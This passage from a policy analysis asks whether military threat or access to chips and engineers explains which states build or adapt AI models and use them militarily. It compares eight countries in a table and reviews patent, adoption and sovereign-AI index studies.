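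Canada faced no serious military threat when it made these choices. Its motive was economic: it had some of the world's leading AI researchers and wanted to profit from their work. President Trump's talk in 2025 of annexing Canada and the loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have strengthened its fear of dependence, but both came after the programme began. Chatham House finds that legal control over American cloud and AI providers is a growing national security concern for middle powers generally.

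Switzerland is the strongest evidence for the access explanation. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. All its parameters are active, so training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the estimate for Large 4. Switzerland is neutral, rich and surrounded by friendly countries. Unlike Norway, it already had a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 suitable chips.

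Both countries had access to electricity and foreign investment, so the difference seems to lie in who controlled the chips. But the Swiss government had chosen to pay for its supercomputer, and the Swiss developers wanted a transparent alternative to commercial models, so Switzerland had a motive as well as access.

### Comparing the cases

An asterisk marks the author's judgement.

| State | Threat | Compute | Use of open weights | Frontier training | Military use |
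|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Very high* | Low* | Adapts Gemma | None known | Extensive, mostly drones* |
| Russia | High, in its leaders' view* | Low for its size* | Runs Qwen and DeepSeek | Large models, but behind the frontier* | Extensive* |
| Iran | Very high* | Very low* | Open-source national platform | None known | Some, hard to verify* |
| North Korea | High, in its leaders' view* | Very low* | Unknown | None known | Some, hard to verify* |
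| Norway | Moderate* | High, mostly for foreign firms* | Adapts Mistral models | None known | Limited* |
| Iceland | Low* | High for its population* | Minor* | None known | None known |
| Canada | Low until 2025* | High* | Cohere publishes some of its own | Large models, but behind the frontier* | Limited* |
| Switzerland | Low* | High, with a large public share* | Publishes Apertus | Large model, but behind the frontier* | Limited* |

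Threat is most closely associated with military use of AI. All four threatened states have adopted AI in their armed forces, regardless of how much compute they had, while none of the safer states has made a comparable effort. But one threatened state, Russia, and two safe ones, Canada and Switzerland, have trained large models. Each has engineers, money and at least a few thousand chips. Ukraine has the engineers but spends its money on the war.

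The table measures only military threat, but states have other needs. Canada wants economic growth, and Switzerland wants a model it can inspect. A row with a low threat and a large model therefore doesn't prove that access alone was enough.

The choice of cases also favours the need explanation, because all four threatened states are well known for their drones, missiles or hackers. Many poor countries with dangerous neighbours have announced almost nothing about AI, and a fair test would include them. Secrecy could bias the table the other way, because Iran and North Korea have good reason to hide successful projects, although they also exaggerate their weapons. The safer states are mostly American allies or close partners. Good relations with Washington can both reduce a threat and improve the supply of chips, so the two effects are hard to separate.

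### Cross-country studies of AI

Statistical studies could include the countries that case studies leave out, but no published study appears to have separated the effects of threat and capacity on the pursuit of AI, as Jo and Gartzke did for nuclear weapons.

The closest study is *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities*, by Kouakou and Szego (2024). They counted how often 36 types of AI technology appeared in the same patents as other technologies used in defence. The patents were filed between 1990 and 2020 and came from 33 countries with defence industries. They combined the counts into a score from 0 to 1 and compared it with a 0-to-5 index of how well each country innovates, which covers such things as the range of its patents and how much they build on domestic knowledge.

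A one-point rise in the innovation index increased the defence AI score by about 7 per cent. Higher military spending also raised the score. The innovation result held when Kouakou and Szego removed the United States, which was far ahead of every other country, and when they considered only NATO members. Because defence AI might also improve innovation, they used earlier innovation scores and estimated the part of innovation that general research spending and tax revenue could explain. This estimate is valid only if research spending and tax revenue affect defence AI solely through innovation, which is doubtful, because a government with more tax revenue can also buy more military software.

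Their findings support the view that access explains which states develop military AI. They don't show whether threat explains it better, because military spending reflects wealth and domestic politics as well as danger. Patents are also a poor guide to which states use military AI. Russia ranked thirtieth of the 33 countries, but it now uses AI in a major war.

Civilian adoption seems to follow access too. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares three sets of national adoption data with each country's income, its share of white-collar jobs and how exposed its work is to AI. Exposure predicted adoption on its own, but added almost nothing once the models included income and white-collar jobs. None of the models includes military threat, and the adoption data measure how many people or firms use AI, which can grow without any decision by the state.

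Government strategies are a closer measure of pursuit, but they hardly distinguish between countries. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* counts 95 national strategies by the end of 2025, and 71 of the 74 it compares on this point support AI research. Publishing a strategy also takes little effort. Science|Business summarises a study of defence AI in 25 countries that looks at practice instead. The study finds that armed forces mostly use AI to process large amounts of data, but it consists of national case studies rather than a statistical test.

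The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has the most promising data, an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, counts 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions as of January 2026. Fifty are language models, and the developers of 40 have disclosed how they built them: 17 from scratch, 19 from existing open weights and four using both methods. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 21 from-scratch projects below the frontier by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

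The governments training models from scratch include Switzerland and Spain as well as South Korea and India, so a state can do this without facing a severe military threat. Most other countries adapt foreign models because it costs far less, and three-fifths of the models they start from are American, according to CNAS (2026). We can't tell from either pattern whether a threatened government is more likely to start a project than a safe one with the same resources.

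Researchers could answer this question by adding countries with no projects to the index and recording each country's rivals, income, engineers and chips before its first project began. They would need to analyse military systems, adapted models and training from scratch separately. They would also have to count only the chips that a government can use. Most of the chips in Norway are for Microsoft's use, so counting them all would make Norway appear to have turned down an opportunity that it mostly didn't have.
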